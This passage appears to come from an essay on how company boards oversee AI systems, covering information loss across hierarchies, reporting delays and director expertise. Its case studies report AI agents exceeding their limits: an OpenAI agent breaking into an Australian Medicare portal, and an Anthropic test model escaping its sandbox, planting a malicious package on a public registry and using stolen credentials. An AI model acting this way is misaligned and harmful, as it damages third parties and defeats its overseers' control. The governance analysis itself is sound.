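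The calculation also leaves out false alarms, and filtering them out is a good reason to have intermediate levels. Suppose engineers raise 1,010 concerns in a year, of which 10 are genuine, and each of four levels passes on 80% of the genuine concerns but only 20% of the false ones. The board receives about four genuine warnings and between one and two false ones. About 1% of the concerns the engineers raise are genuine, compared with about 72% of those that reach the board. Without the intermediate levels, the board would receive all 10 genuine warnings along with 1,000 false ones, and would not have time to sort them.

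The loss at each level depends on how supervision works, as Calvo and Wellisz showed in 1978. In their model, the height of the hierarchy does not limit the firm's size if employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them, but it may if they can tell. The model concerns how hard people work, but the idea plausibly extends to reporting. A manager who knows that somebody might compare the original warnings with the ones that reached the board has a reason to pass more of them on.

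### Judgement is harder to pass on than figures

Often only part of a warning reaches senior managers. An engineer might tell her team lead that an agent has seemed different since the last update. The lead can ask what she means and watch a few runs with her, but the head of safety receives only a note that the failure rate has not changed.

The failure rate is hard information, which people can write down as figures and pass on intact. The engineer's impression is soft information, judgement and context that lose meaning as people pass them on. *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein, 2000) defines soft information as information that only the person who produced it can directly verify. In the paper's example, a loan officer believes that the president of a small company is honest, prudent and hardworking. The officer can write this in a report, but his superiors cannot check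 it as they could check a tax return.

In Stein's 2002 theory, much of the loss occurs before anyone writes a report. For example, a loan officer in Little Rock might work hard to learn about local businesses, only for a superior to decide that prospects are better in Tulsa and move the money there. The officer can't act on what he knows or convince anyone else of it, so his work is wasted. If he expects this to happen, he learns less in the first place.

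The model makes this precise. A firm has two divisions with two projects each, and four units of capital. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad and can take up to two units. A good project yields g(1) with one unit and g(2) with two, and a bad project yields b(1) with one. A manager who has two units but does not know which projects are good puts one unit into each. A manager who does know can put both units into the good project whenever there is exactly one. On average, the knowledge is worth:

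(g(2) − g(1) − b(1)) / 2

Suppose g(1) = 10, g(2) = 16 and b(1) = 4. An uninformed manager can then expect 14 and an informed one 15, so the knowledge is worth 1, but only to a manager with exactly two units to place. A division with no capital has nothing to decide, and a division with all four units can fund both projects fully. If head office gives everything to one division half of the time, the average value of the knowledge falls to 0.5, and the manager has less reason to acquire it.

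Hard information has the opposite effect. Managers who can prove that their projects are good get more capital, so they do more research than they would if they ran their own small firms, and may even do too much. Stein suggests that if people can harden information by writing it up, a hierarchy will produce too many reports and too little knowledge that is difficult to document. A safety team in such a company might produce excellent evaluation scores but stop reading strange traces, because nobody above them would act on an impression.

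### Bank loans in Argentina

Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, tested whether distance changes the information that people use. They used the 1998 credit files of all 424 corporate clients of a large multinational bank in Argentina. For each client, one of 26 loan officers had collected the same two kinds of information. The objective information came from audited accounts and covered debt, profitability, cash flow and size. The subjective information was a set of 18 scores the officer gave the client on qualities such as its managers' professionalism and ability to act decisively. The bank combined each kind into an index.

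The loan officer approved some loans personally, and others went to one of four higher levels. Rules in the bank's manual set the level before the officer began detailed research, based on factors such as the loan's size and the client's credit history, so officers could not keep decisions about clients they liked for themselves.

Liberti and Mian then compared how much credit the bank approved for clients with better and worse scores. The table shows the approximate difference in approved credit when a client scored one standard deviation higher on one index and the same on the other.

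| Level that approved the loan | Higher subjective score | Higher objective score |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | About 50% more credit | No clear difference |
| Levels 3 to 5 | No clear difference | More than twice as much credit |

The loan officer's judgement of a client made a large difference when the officer or someone one level up decided, and practically none when someone higher up did. Higher levels handled larger clients with more complicated requests, which could have produced this pattern, but it remained when Liberti and Mian compared clients of the same loan officer and adjusted for the variables in the bank's rules.

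The change came abruptly between levels 2 and 3. Approvers at level 2 always worked in the same branch as the loan officer, and those at levels 4 and 5 never did. At level 3, approvers for 17 of the 54 clients worked in the officer's branch and the rest worked elsewhere. Those who worked elsewhere relied far more on the accounts than those in the officer's branch. They also seemed to give less weight to the officer's judgement, though this estimate is too imprecise to prove much with only 54 clients. Scores for management quality and competitive position lost more influence at higher levels than scores that officers could partly take from published data.

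This suggests that passing information up one level may do little harm if the two people see each other every day. Experience with each other might substitute for daily contact. Among loan officers who had been at the bank for seven years or more, the higher levels discounted subjective scores much less. But that result is fragile, because it loses statistical significance if the researchers set the cutoff at the median length of service.

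Liberti and Mian found that people at the top of the bank based their decisions on different evidence from people at the bottom, even though the same officer had put both kinds in the file. They did not show that the distant approvers made worse decisions. Later defaults and profits did not differ systematically between clients approved at high and low levels, but Liberti and Mian consider these poor measures because Argentina went through an economic crisis in 2001 and their files did not include rejected applications. A charming company president might also find it harder to fool a distant approver.

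Qian, Strahan and Yang (2010) found something similar at a large state-owned bank in China. Its internal assessments of borrowers influenced loans less when a higher-level branch, rather than the branch that wrote the assessment, made the decision. Their influence grew after reforms in 2002 and 2003 delegated lending decisions and made individuals more accountable for them.

Unlike small businesses, AI systems can record nearly everything they do. A director could in principle open the same log as the engineer and read the same commands. But the engineer knows what is normal for this agent, while the director would need someone to point out anything odd. Companies can turn some of the engineer's knowledge into measurements, much as credit scoring has done with some of what loan officers know. For example, they can report how far an agent's behaviour departs from its usual range, but only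 for the kinds of behaviour somebody has thought to measure.

### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger was destroyed on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts on board, after an O-ring seal failed in one of its booster rockets. A presidential commission found that those who decided to launch "were unaware" of the recent problems with the seal, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Yet NASA reviewed the boosters before every flight, and its contractor's engineers had been studying damage to the seals for years.

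The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls part of the explanation "structural secrecy", the title of a chapter in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The Field Guide, a reference site on psychological safety, describes it as the way an organisation's structure, with its division of labour and separate work groups, kept anyone from putting all the information together. This can happen without anyone deliberately hiding information.

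*Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) describes the teleconference that linked 34 people at three sites on the evening before the Challenger launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster contractor, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, but some of their hurriedly prepared charts contradicted this advice. NASA's engineering culture accepted hunches in the laboratory but required quantitative analysis for launch decisions. The engineers had only an observation and a worry, which did not meet that standard.

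The Thiokol group then left the call to confer, and four of its managers reversed the recommendation. When NASA's managers asked whether anyone had more to say, nobody spoke up. People at the other two sites did not realise that the engineers still objected. The engineers did not know that the top decision maker at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had been listing the people he would need to call to stop the launch. Sharing either fact on the call might have changed the outcome.

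Engineers had already left much of their concern out of formal reports. They grew more worried during 1985, but in official reviews they continued to recommend the boosters as an acceptable risk. From the middle of that year, the O-rings eroded on every flight, and the engineers took the repetition as a sign that they understood the problem. An administrator who read only the official reviews would have seen repeated approvals. Five warnings may therefore not be much better than one, because the people closest to the system may no longer regard the fifth as a warning.

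The commission and Vaughan disagreed about the cause of the disaster. The commission held that managers had broken rules about passing information up. Vaughan studied the records in the National Archives and concluded that the managers had followed every launch rule and that the disaster was a mistake rather than misconduct. If the commission was right, NASA could solve the problem by replacing the managers and tightening the rules, which Vaughan says was broadly its strategy.

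Seventeen years later, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* reports that investigators again found "concerns not voiced" and information "overlooked or dropped from briefings". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board added that oversight suffered because the shuttle programme's safety processes had been silent. The repetition favours Vaughan's view, although two accidents at one agency do not show how common the problem is elsewhere.

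### People choose what to report

Structural secrecy can occur even if everyone wants the truth to come out, and in many companies some people would rather it did not. The person who tells the board about an AI system may have built it or promised customers a launch date.

In Stein's model, division managers always want more capital, so they tell the chief executive that both of their projects are good whenever she asks, and she learns nothing from the answer. She also wants more capital when she reports to shareholders, so they cannot believe what she tells them and give the firm a fixed amount. Liberti and Mian describe a milder possibility, from earlier theory by Crawford and Sobel, in which people whose interests differ from their superior's make their information vaguer.

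People who report to the same superior for years have a reputation to protect, which limits how selectively they report. Liberti and Mian doubt that manipulation explains much of what they found. Loan officers needed to give accurate information to win promotion, and their scores lost no influence with the approver one level up, even though they would have had the same reason to mislead that approver.

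A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose a team has five ways to test whether an agent stays within its scope, and an unsafe agent passes each test with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that it passes at least one is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

In 83% of such cases, a manager who reports only the best result could truthfully tell the board that the agent had passed a scope test. The board would need to know how many tests the team ran, which a short summary may well omit.

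OpenAI's directors made the best-known complaint of this kind at an AI company. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Helen Toner, a director at the time, said on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes, and that this made it practically impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked.

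Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that the company was disappointed that Toner had returned to these issues, and he pointed to an independent review of the dismissal. According to Stokel-Walker, the review found that a breakdown in trust had prompted the decision, rather than concerns about AI safety.

That finding explains why the board acted, but not what the directors had been told. It is compatible with Toner's account, since directors who think their information is unreliable have a reason to stop trusting the person who supplies it. However, her account comes from one side of a bitter dispute, and the events she describes could have more than one cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview", so its managers may have thought it too minor to take to the board. A director who reads about the product on Twitter cannot easily tell whether managers misjudged what the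 board needed to know or deliberately concealed it.

### When the approved system becomes a different one

Even a complete and honest report can mislead a board that assumes the company still uses an AI system in the way the board approved. *Board Oversight of AI*, a July 2026 article by Erpenbach on the Oxford Business Law Blog, argues that a system can keep its approval, its documentation and its place on the risk register while its practical role changes. Unlike the drift that clinical safety officers watch for in the CT tool, this kind can occur while performance stays the same, because people start using the system for something else.

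Erpenbach lists several ways this can happen. The provider may update the model, or the company may connect it to new data or other tools. Staff may start using a document-summarising program to rank documents as well, which can expose the company to different legal risks. A tool meant to support a decision can end up making it if people defer to the tool and sign off as a formality. Often nobody submits a new request for approval, because under the approval process none of this counts as new.

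For example, suppose the board approved the hospital's CT tool as a second check, when radiologists read every scan within the hour, flagged or not. A year later, a busy department uses the flags to decide which scans to read first, and unflagged scans wait for six hours. The tool still misses 5% of bleeds, so the dashboard shows no change. But a patient whose bleed it misses now waits five hours longer for treatment.

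Drift can make the figures look better. If managers give an agent permission to do more, some actions that used to count as breaches fall within its scope. The share of runs "within scope" then rises even if the agent behaves as before, and the board would see this as progress.

Erpenbach recommends what she calls functional continuity review, a periodic check that the system still shapes the same decision and carries the same risk as when the board approved it. She wants boards to ask what the system now does and who relies on it, and to treat important updates, changes of provider and new integrations as possible reasons to reopen an approval. Her article is an argument, with no data on how often approved systems drift. Such drift is plausible, though, because the changes she describes are a normal part of running software.

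A provider may update its model many times a year, too often for a board to reconsider its approval each time. Somebody below the board therefore has to judge whether a change is important enough to report, and that person will often be the manager who asked for the change. The board can limit that person's discretion by writing down, when it first approves a system, what the system is for, who may rely on it and which changes would require a new decision.

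## How long does a problem take to reach someone who can correct it?

Suppose a manager does report an important change in an AI system, and reports it honestly. The report still takes time to reach the board, and the system usually keeps running in the meantime. Oversight latency, the whole time from fault to correction, has five parts:

latency = detection + triage + escalation + decision + implementation

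| Part | It ends when | Effect of organisational distance |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the fault | Small, because it depends on how well people monitor the system |
| Triage | Somebody has judged whether the fault is real and how serious it is | Small at first, but each level may repeat the work |
| Escalation | A person or body with enough authority knows about it | Large, because every handover adds a delay |
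| Decision | That person or body has chosen what to do | Large, because higher bodies meet less often |
| Implementation | The correction takes effect | Moderate, because the order has to travel back down, though the technical work is the same |

Detection can even be quicker further up, where a chart may reveal a gradual decline that people handling single cases miss.

The total delay is the sum of its stages only if each stage starts after the previous one ends. An engineer who suspects a problem can stop the system before finishing triage, which can save days if the suspicion is right.

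### The Medicare portal

The delays in one Australian incident are unusually well documented. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI model assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The model was running without the safeguards of the company's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

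| Period | Length | What happened | Part of the latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach | Detection |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI had documented the breach but not told Australia | Triage, escalation and decision at OpenAI |
| 10 to 11 September | 1.5 days | OpenAI's email sat unread at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | Escalation |
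| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | The agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline | Triage, decision and implementation at the agency |

Detection took up to 54 of about 88 days. OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing billions of earlier runs after its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, in July. Better access to senior people at OpenAI could not have sped up detection, because nobody had anything to report yet.

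The 29 days that followed are harder to excuse. OpenAI then sent its warning to an address for tip-offs from the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the minister responsible admitted that staff looked at this inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. (The 84 days run from 18 June, the date in the United States when the breach occurred. On Australian clocks the gap was 83 days.)

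The agency's executives took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September. Their minister's senior advisers heard about the breach on 17 September, and the prime minister's office on 19 September. If the agency had needed the prime minister's approval, the portal would have stayed online for at least four more days. The correction was quick at this stage because people fairly low in the government had the authority to take the portal offline.

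Taking the portal offline closed its weakness but did not change the agent or how OpenAI reported such incidents. Those were for OpenAI to correct. OpenAI accepted in its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia*, that it should have responded better.

### Triage decides who hears about it

Services Australia rated the breach "low" in impact, and a briefing for the minister described it as having no regulatory implications. Within days of that briefing, the prime minister discussed the breach at the United Nations General Assembly and the government ordered an urgent review.

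OpenAI seems to have made a similar misjudgement. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon said that the company had treated the breach as a technical matter and that this was not enough, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, which relays the Guardian's account. The low rating was defensible on technical grounds, because nobody had found any sign that the agent had read patients' records. But an AI agent had broken into a government system on its own initiative, and that mattered to people who had no interest in the technical details.

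The agency also had incomplete facts. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. The minister's briefing gave the same assurance in very similar words. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) shows that OpenAI's fuller account, later in September, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An early error in triage can therefore pass through every later level, because people further up usually rely on the first assessment and cannot repeat it.

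### Waiting for the next board meeting

A company's board adds a delay of its own, which is easy to calculate. Suppose it holds eight evenly spaced meetings a year, so that they are 52 / 8 = 6.5 weeks apart. A problem that arises at a random moment may come just before a meeting or just after one, and every wait between zero and 6.5 weeks is equally likely. The average wait is half the interval:

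6.5 / 2 = 3.25 weeks

If a board holds n evenly spaced meetings a year, the average wait for the next meeting is 26/n weeks. That is 6.5 weeks with four meetings a year and a little over two weeks with twelve.

Real waits tend to be longer than this. If managers have to submit papers a week before each meeting, a problem that arises in the final week misses that meeting, and the average wait rises to 4.25 weeks. Uneven spacing also lengthens the wait. With four gaps of three weeks and four of ten, the board still meets eight times a year, but a problem is more likely to arise during a long gap than a short one. The average wait is then about 4.2 weeks, even without a deadline for papers.

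*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a security test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems. The model was supposed to have no internet access, but it did. It wrote a malicious software package and uploaded it to a public registry that programmers use worldwide. The registry's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour. By then it had run on 15 real systems, and the model had used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.

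If a board meets every 6.5 weeks, the chance that a meeting begins in any given hour is 1 in 1,092. The board would have to meet every two hours, day and night, to cut the average wait for a meeting to one hour. No realistic change to its schedule would make the board useful against a fault this fast.

### A board can meet tomorrow

In a crisis, directors can hold a call within a day, sometimes within hours, instead of waiting for the next scheduled meeting. So the average of 3.25 weeks exaggerates how slow a board is once it knows that something is badly wrong.

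However, an emergency meeting shortens only the wait for the board's decision. Suppose staff notice a fault after six hours and spend two hours on triage. The warning then goes through four handovers of a day each, and the correction takes three days. If the board waits for its next scheduled meeting, the total is about 30 days on average. If it meets within a day of receiving the warning, the total falls to a little over eight days.

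Suppose detection takes 54 days, as it may have in the Medicare case, and everything else stays the same. The emergency meeting then reduces the total from about 84 days to about 62. The board saves the same three weeks, but most of the delay comes before anyone could call a meeting.

Somebody has to decide that a problem deserves an urgent meeting. A breach that staff have marked as low impact will go into the next quarterly report, if it reaches the board at all. The ability to meet quickly therefore helps mainly with problems that people recognise as serious from the start.

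Letting someone closer to the system decide is often faster. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it began reviewing their transcripts, as soon as it saw signs that a model might have reached the internet. It did not identify all three incidents until the next day. Stopping a test on suspicion delays a developer's work, whereas withdrawing the hospital's CT tool on suspicion could delay treatment for patients whose bleeds it would have found. The people closest to a system can therefore act first more easily when a mistaken stop does little harm and can be reversed.

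### Three developers compared

In similar incidents during security tests in May, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies, in one case by guessing a password. Irregular, a firm that tests the security of AI models, ran these tests and the ones in which Anthropic's incidents occurred. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July. The Medicare breach was public by 24 September, the date of Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

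| Incident | Act | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Earliest in April; other dates unknown | 24 July | 27 July, though Anthropic had still not reached one of the three by 30 July | 30 July |
| Google: three companies | May; exact dates unknown | Unknown; Irregular told developers in late July | Unknown | 18 September |

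Anthropic sent notices within three days of finding the incidents and published its account three days later. But between 85 and 114 days had already passed since the earliest incident, depending on when in April it happened. The organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed were faulty. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time and checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The operating team and the safety staff are responsible for both, but executives decide whether to fund the work.

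Anthropic's incidents went undetected for about three months, largely because the company wasn't looking for them. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic began its review on 23 July, and by the next day it had found all three incidents. Publication isn't one of the five parts of latency, because a company can correct its own system in private, but it can shorten detection at other companies, as it did here.

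Google, by contrast, confirmed its incidents only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. It said it had no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Gemini had stopped by itself in each case. Irregular had also already told the affected developers, so they could start investigating without a public announcement. But developers that use other testing firms lost several weeks in which they could have checked for the same fault.

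Developers have good reason to delay publishing details of a weakness, because other attackers can use it until the owner has repaired it. OpenAI's framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, published on 16 September, puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware. Services Australia's head of information security also wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's consent. But the case for delaying publication doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the owner, who cannot repair a weakness without knowing about it.

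### When the legal clocks start

Some jurisdictions now set deadlines for developers to report incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable AI models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

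The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires an initial report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The initial deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. New York's RAISE Act will set a single limit of 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

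The California and EU reporting deadlines both run from when the developer learns of the problem, so neither limits how long detection can take. If a 15-day deadline of this kind had applied to the Medicare breach, it would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email but 69 days after the agent broke in. A developer with poor monitoring could meet every deadline and still report incidents months after they happened, and a developer that did no monitoring would have nothing to report.

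If the deadline were counted from the breach, a company that reviewed its old records and found a breach from April would already have missed it, which would give the company a reason not to look. It seems better to keep counting from discovery and to require enough monitoring and record-keeping that companies find breaches early.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticises the existing rules mainly for what they leave out. It notes that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. California's SB 53 defines critical safety incidents largely in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a technically alarming attack can fall outside the definition. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU rules do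 not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with others.

Several of GovAI's seven recommendations would shorten parts of this delay. Rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its developer, would help with detection. Mandatory reporting would extend to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, where the Medicare, Anthropic and Google breaches all occurred. Pilot schemes would offer some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. At the implementation stage, developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they had made them.

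The brief also recommends reporting near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines as events that could have led to harm but did not. Gemini's intrusions might count if they did no damage. Such reports would let authorities see a recurring fault before it hurts anyone, but there would be many of them, and most would lead to nothing useful. An authority that received them all would have to sort them itself, with the same risk that a serious case sits in an inbox for days. GovAI's case for reporting near misses is therefore stronger if governments also pay for people to read the reports.

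### Which faults can wait for a quarterly review?

Whether a delay matters depends on how fast the harm grows and whether anyone can undo it. If an agent deletes a database that has no backup, even a correction within minutes is too late. The number of victims grows with each minute of delay if an agent publishes a malicious package. The useful safeguards against such faults are automatic checks, limits set in advance, and people with authority to stop the system immediately.

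Other faults develop so slowly that a faster review would find nothing. Suppose the company's hospitals see 100 patients with bleeds a week and the CT tool normally misses 5% of them. The tool then drifts, and its miss rate rises by 0.2 percentage points every week. After four weeks, it has missed about 22 bleeds instead of the expected 20. This number often varies by four or five by chance, so a monthly review would give little reason for alarm. After 13 weeks, the tool has missed about 83 bleeds instead of the expected 65. That total usually varies by about eight, so the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

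A quarterly review would find the drift, but by then the tool would have missed bleeds in 18 additional patients. The safety officers should therefore watch the running total themselves rather than leave it to the board, though even they would need several weeks of cases. If a bad update instead caused the tool to miss half of all bleeds, it would miss about seven a day rather than fewer than one, and staff who were counting could see the problem within a day or two instead of several weeks.

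A bad incentive is often slow to surface in the same way. In *From systems of record to systems of trust*, a commentary for the World Economic Forum, Sharma imagines a purchasing agent that does exactly what the company asked and negotiates prices so low that an important supplier collapses. Sharma concludes that boards should examine the objective they give an agent instead of its individual decisions, and should require human authorisation at defined points for high-stakes actions. He also argues that reviewing agents' actions after the fact is hopeless because agents act so fast.

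That last claim doesn't fit his own example very well. The agent may send its offers in seconds, but a supplier would more likely weaken over months, with late deliveries and complaints. A board that reviewed the agent's objective every quarter, with figures on the suppliers' condition as well as on savings, would have a fair chance of stepping in before the collapse.

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review of pull requests declined over many months. If the directors' papers had included the review rate every quarter, they would have had several chances to question the target for merged pull requests.

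## Does expertise make up for distance?

A director who learns that people are reviewing a smaller share of code changes still has to judge whether that is a problem. Someone who knows the subject can judge that better, so expertise might make up for some of what directors lose by being far from the system. But at least three kinds of expertise are relevant to overseeing an AI system, and few people have all of them. The table shows how each might help if the hospital's CT tool began to miss more bleeds.

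| Expertise | A question it would prompt | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| How the model behaves | Did the vendor's last update change how the tool reads images from the older scanner? | The vendor's engineers |
| The field of use | Are these bleeds that need surgery tonight, or small ones that would heal anyway? | Radiologists and emergency clinicians |
| How organisations fail | Who noticed first, and why did the news take six weeks to get here? | Safety staff, auditors, and some executives and directors |

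At an AI developer, by contrast, the operating team's engineers know how the model behaves but may know little about the places where an agent ends up. Anyone who had worked in a health ministry would probably have seen at once that the Medicare breach was more than a technical matter. Directors are most likely to know about organisations, because many of them have run one or seen one go wrong. A director who knows the history of Challenger might ask whether any engineer still objects to a launch, and that question requires no knowledge of machine learning.

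Expertise helps overseers most with interpreting information. It helps them obtain information only indirectly, because an expert knows what to ask for but someone else still has to provide it. It does nothing about delays, such as a report that arrives two months late.

### How many directors know about AI?

US-listed companies describe their directors in proxy statements, which they send to shareholders before the annual vote. The accounting firm EY counts how many of these statements mention AI. Henderson and Smith (2026), in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, report that 37% of S&P 500 companies cited AI experience for at least one director this year, up from 11% in 2022. The share of directors with cited AI experience is much smaller, at 5%, up from 1%. If a typical board has ten members, that is one such director for every two boards. Boards that have any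 would have about 1.4 on average, so most of them probably rely on a single person.

The figures look higher among the largest companies. *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures* (Niemann, 2025) found that 44% of Fortune 100 companies mentioned AI when describing directors' qualifications in 2025, compared with 26% a year earlier. *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (Morrison, 2025) breaks down the same count, which covered 80 companies. It reports that 35% said a director had AI expertise and 15% listed it among the qualifications they were looking for, with some doing both. About 9% of the companies were therefore counted only because they were seeking a director with AI expertise.

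A mention in a biography is also weak evidence of competence. The experience Niemann found ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics. Most companies that added AI to a biography did so for someone already on the board. Some of these directors may have studied AI in the interim, but others may only have had their biographies rewritten. Investors have told EY that they want to see how boards are acquiring AI skills, which gives companies a reason to mention even a short course. The count can also miss directors who understand AI well but whose companies didn't think to say so.

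The result depends heavily on what counts as expertise. In an April Axios article, *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk*, Hawkins (2026) cites a report that only 13% of S&P 500 companies have a director with AI expertise. That is about a third of EY's figure for the same index, and a few months of recruitment can't explain so large a gap.

Surveys of directors mostly measure how much attention boards give to AI. In the National Association of Corporate Directors' *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey*, more than 62% of respondents said they set aside time for the full board to discuss AI. Those discussions could be about using AI to increase sales. The figure doesn't show whether a director could tell a good safety evaluation from a bad one, and it doesn't separate knowledge of models from knowledge of the field or of organisations.

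### When outside directors help and when they hurt

Better evidence on the drawbacks of distance comes from financial economics. Outside directors do not work for the company and have no close business or family ties to its managers. They have less reason than insiders to protect the chief executive, but they also know less about the company. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) measured how this advantage and disadvantage balance.

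Duchin and colleagues used a change in the rules to study how outside directors affect company results. Directly comparing companies with many and few outside directors would be unreliable, because a company in trouble may appoint outsiders to reassure its shareholders, and they would then be associated with poor results they did not cause. Between 1999 and 2003, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and new stock-exchange rules required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, and the exchanges also began to require an independent majority on the whole board. Some companies already met these requirements in 2000. The others (36% of the sample in the paper's 2007 draft) had to appoint more outsiders whether or not their business was doing well. The researchers therefore compared how the two groups' results changed between 2000 and 2005.

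They also needed to know how hard it was for an outsider to understand each company. As Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, explains, they used the forecasts that stock analysts make of a company's earnings. They took information to be costly if few analysts followed the company, if the analysts disagreed with each other, or if their average forecast turned out to be wrong. They combined the three measures into an index, C, and let the effect of outside directors vary with it:

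effect of adding outside directors = β + γC

They found that β was positive and γ negative. Outsiders therefore help a company that is easy to understand, help less as information gets harder to obtain, and harm the company once C exceeds −β/γ. The table gives the estimated effect of a 10% increase in the share of independent directors, as Tung reports it.

| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies with the cheapest information | Quarter with the costliest information |
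|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's Q (market value relative to the replacement cost of assets) | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

When the researchers left out the index, they found no significant effect, because gains at some companies offset losses at others. This may be why many earlier studies concluded that independent directors made no difference.

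To check whether the directors' expertise could explain the pattern, Duchin and colleagues also controlled for financial expertise, university posts, and work as an executive or consultant elsewhere. The pattern remained, and expertise had no statistically significant effect on performance. This counts against the idea that able people can make up for poor information. But none of these measures covered technical knowledge of the company's products, which is what people usually mean by AI expertise.

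The measure of information is rough. Tung points out that independent directors can see much more than stock analysts, so a company that puzzles analysts may be clear to its board. Managers also influence the measure by choosing how much guidance to give analysts. That is partly good news for oversight, because if a company can decide how hard it is to understand, its board can press for it to become easier.

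### From profit to safety

None of the three performance measures records harm. A company that releases an unsafe AI system early may earn more for years, and much of the damage may fall on people who own no shares. An outside director who insisted on a delay would then lower the return on assets while doing what a safety overseer should. So neither the size nor the sign of the estimates can be applied to safety oversight.

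The mechanism behind them applies better to AI. Poorly informed directors may withdraw a CT tool that was saving lives because of one alarming story, or keep one they should have withdrawn because an average looked reassuring. Both mistakes become more likely as the system becomes harder to understand from outside, however independent the directors are.

Independence may also be worth more in safety than in ordinary business. In the theory in Duchin and colleagues' draft, outsiders are useful because insiders gain privately from decisions that are bad for the company. If managers at an AI developer are under heavy pressure to release a product, insiders' judgement on safety is less reliable, and outsiders could be worth having even when they know little. Outsiders would then start to do harm only at a point further along the index. Nobody has estimated where that point lies for safety, and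 an index built on earnings forecasts would not show it, because a company can have predictable profits and an AI system that nobody outside understands.

### Should the board have a designated AI expert?

If information matters so much, boards could appoint a director who can understand it. The D&O Diary's *AI and Corporate Governance* (2026) notes that some commentators now want a specialised AI expert on boards. Gesser, Juergens and Regner (2026), partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, are more cautious in *Board Oversight of AI: Do Boards Need AI Experts?*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in April.

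Gesser and colleagues raise practical objections to reserving a board seat for an AI expert. They argue that few people have both deep knowledge of AI and the qualifications to direct a public company, and that AI is fundamental enough to need a specialist at only a very small percentage of companies. A board with a seat for AI may also be asked why it has none for cybersecurity or political risk. AI experts often come from the technology industry and may own shares in AI companies or do business with vendors. Gesser and colleagues still favour appointing an expert who would also make a good director.

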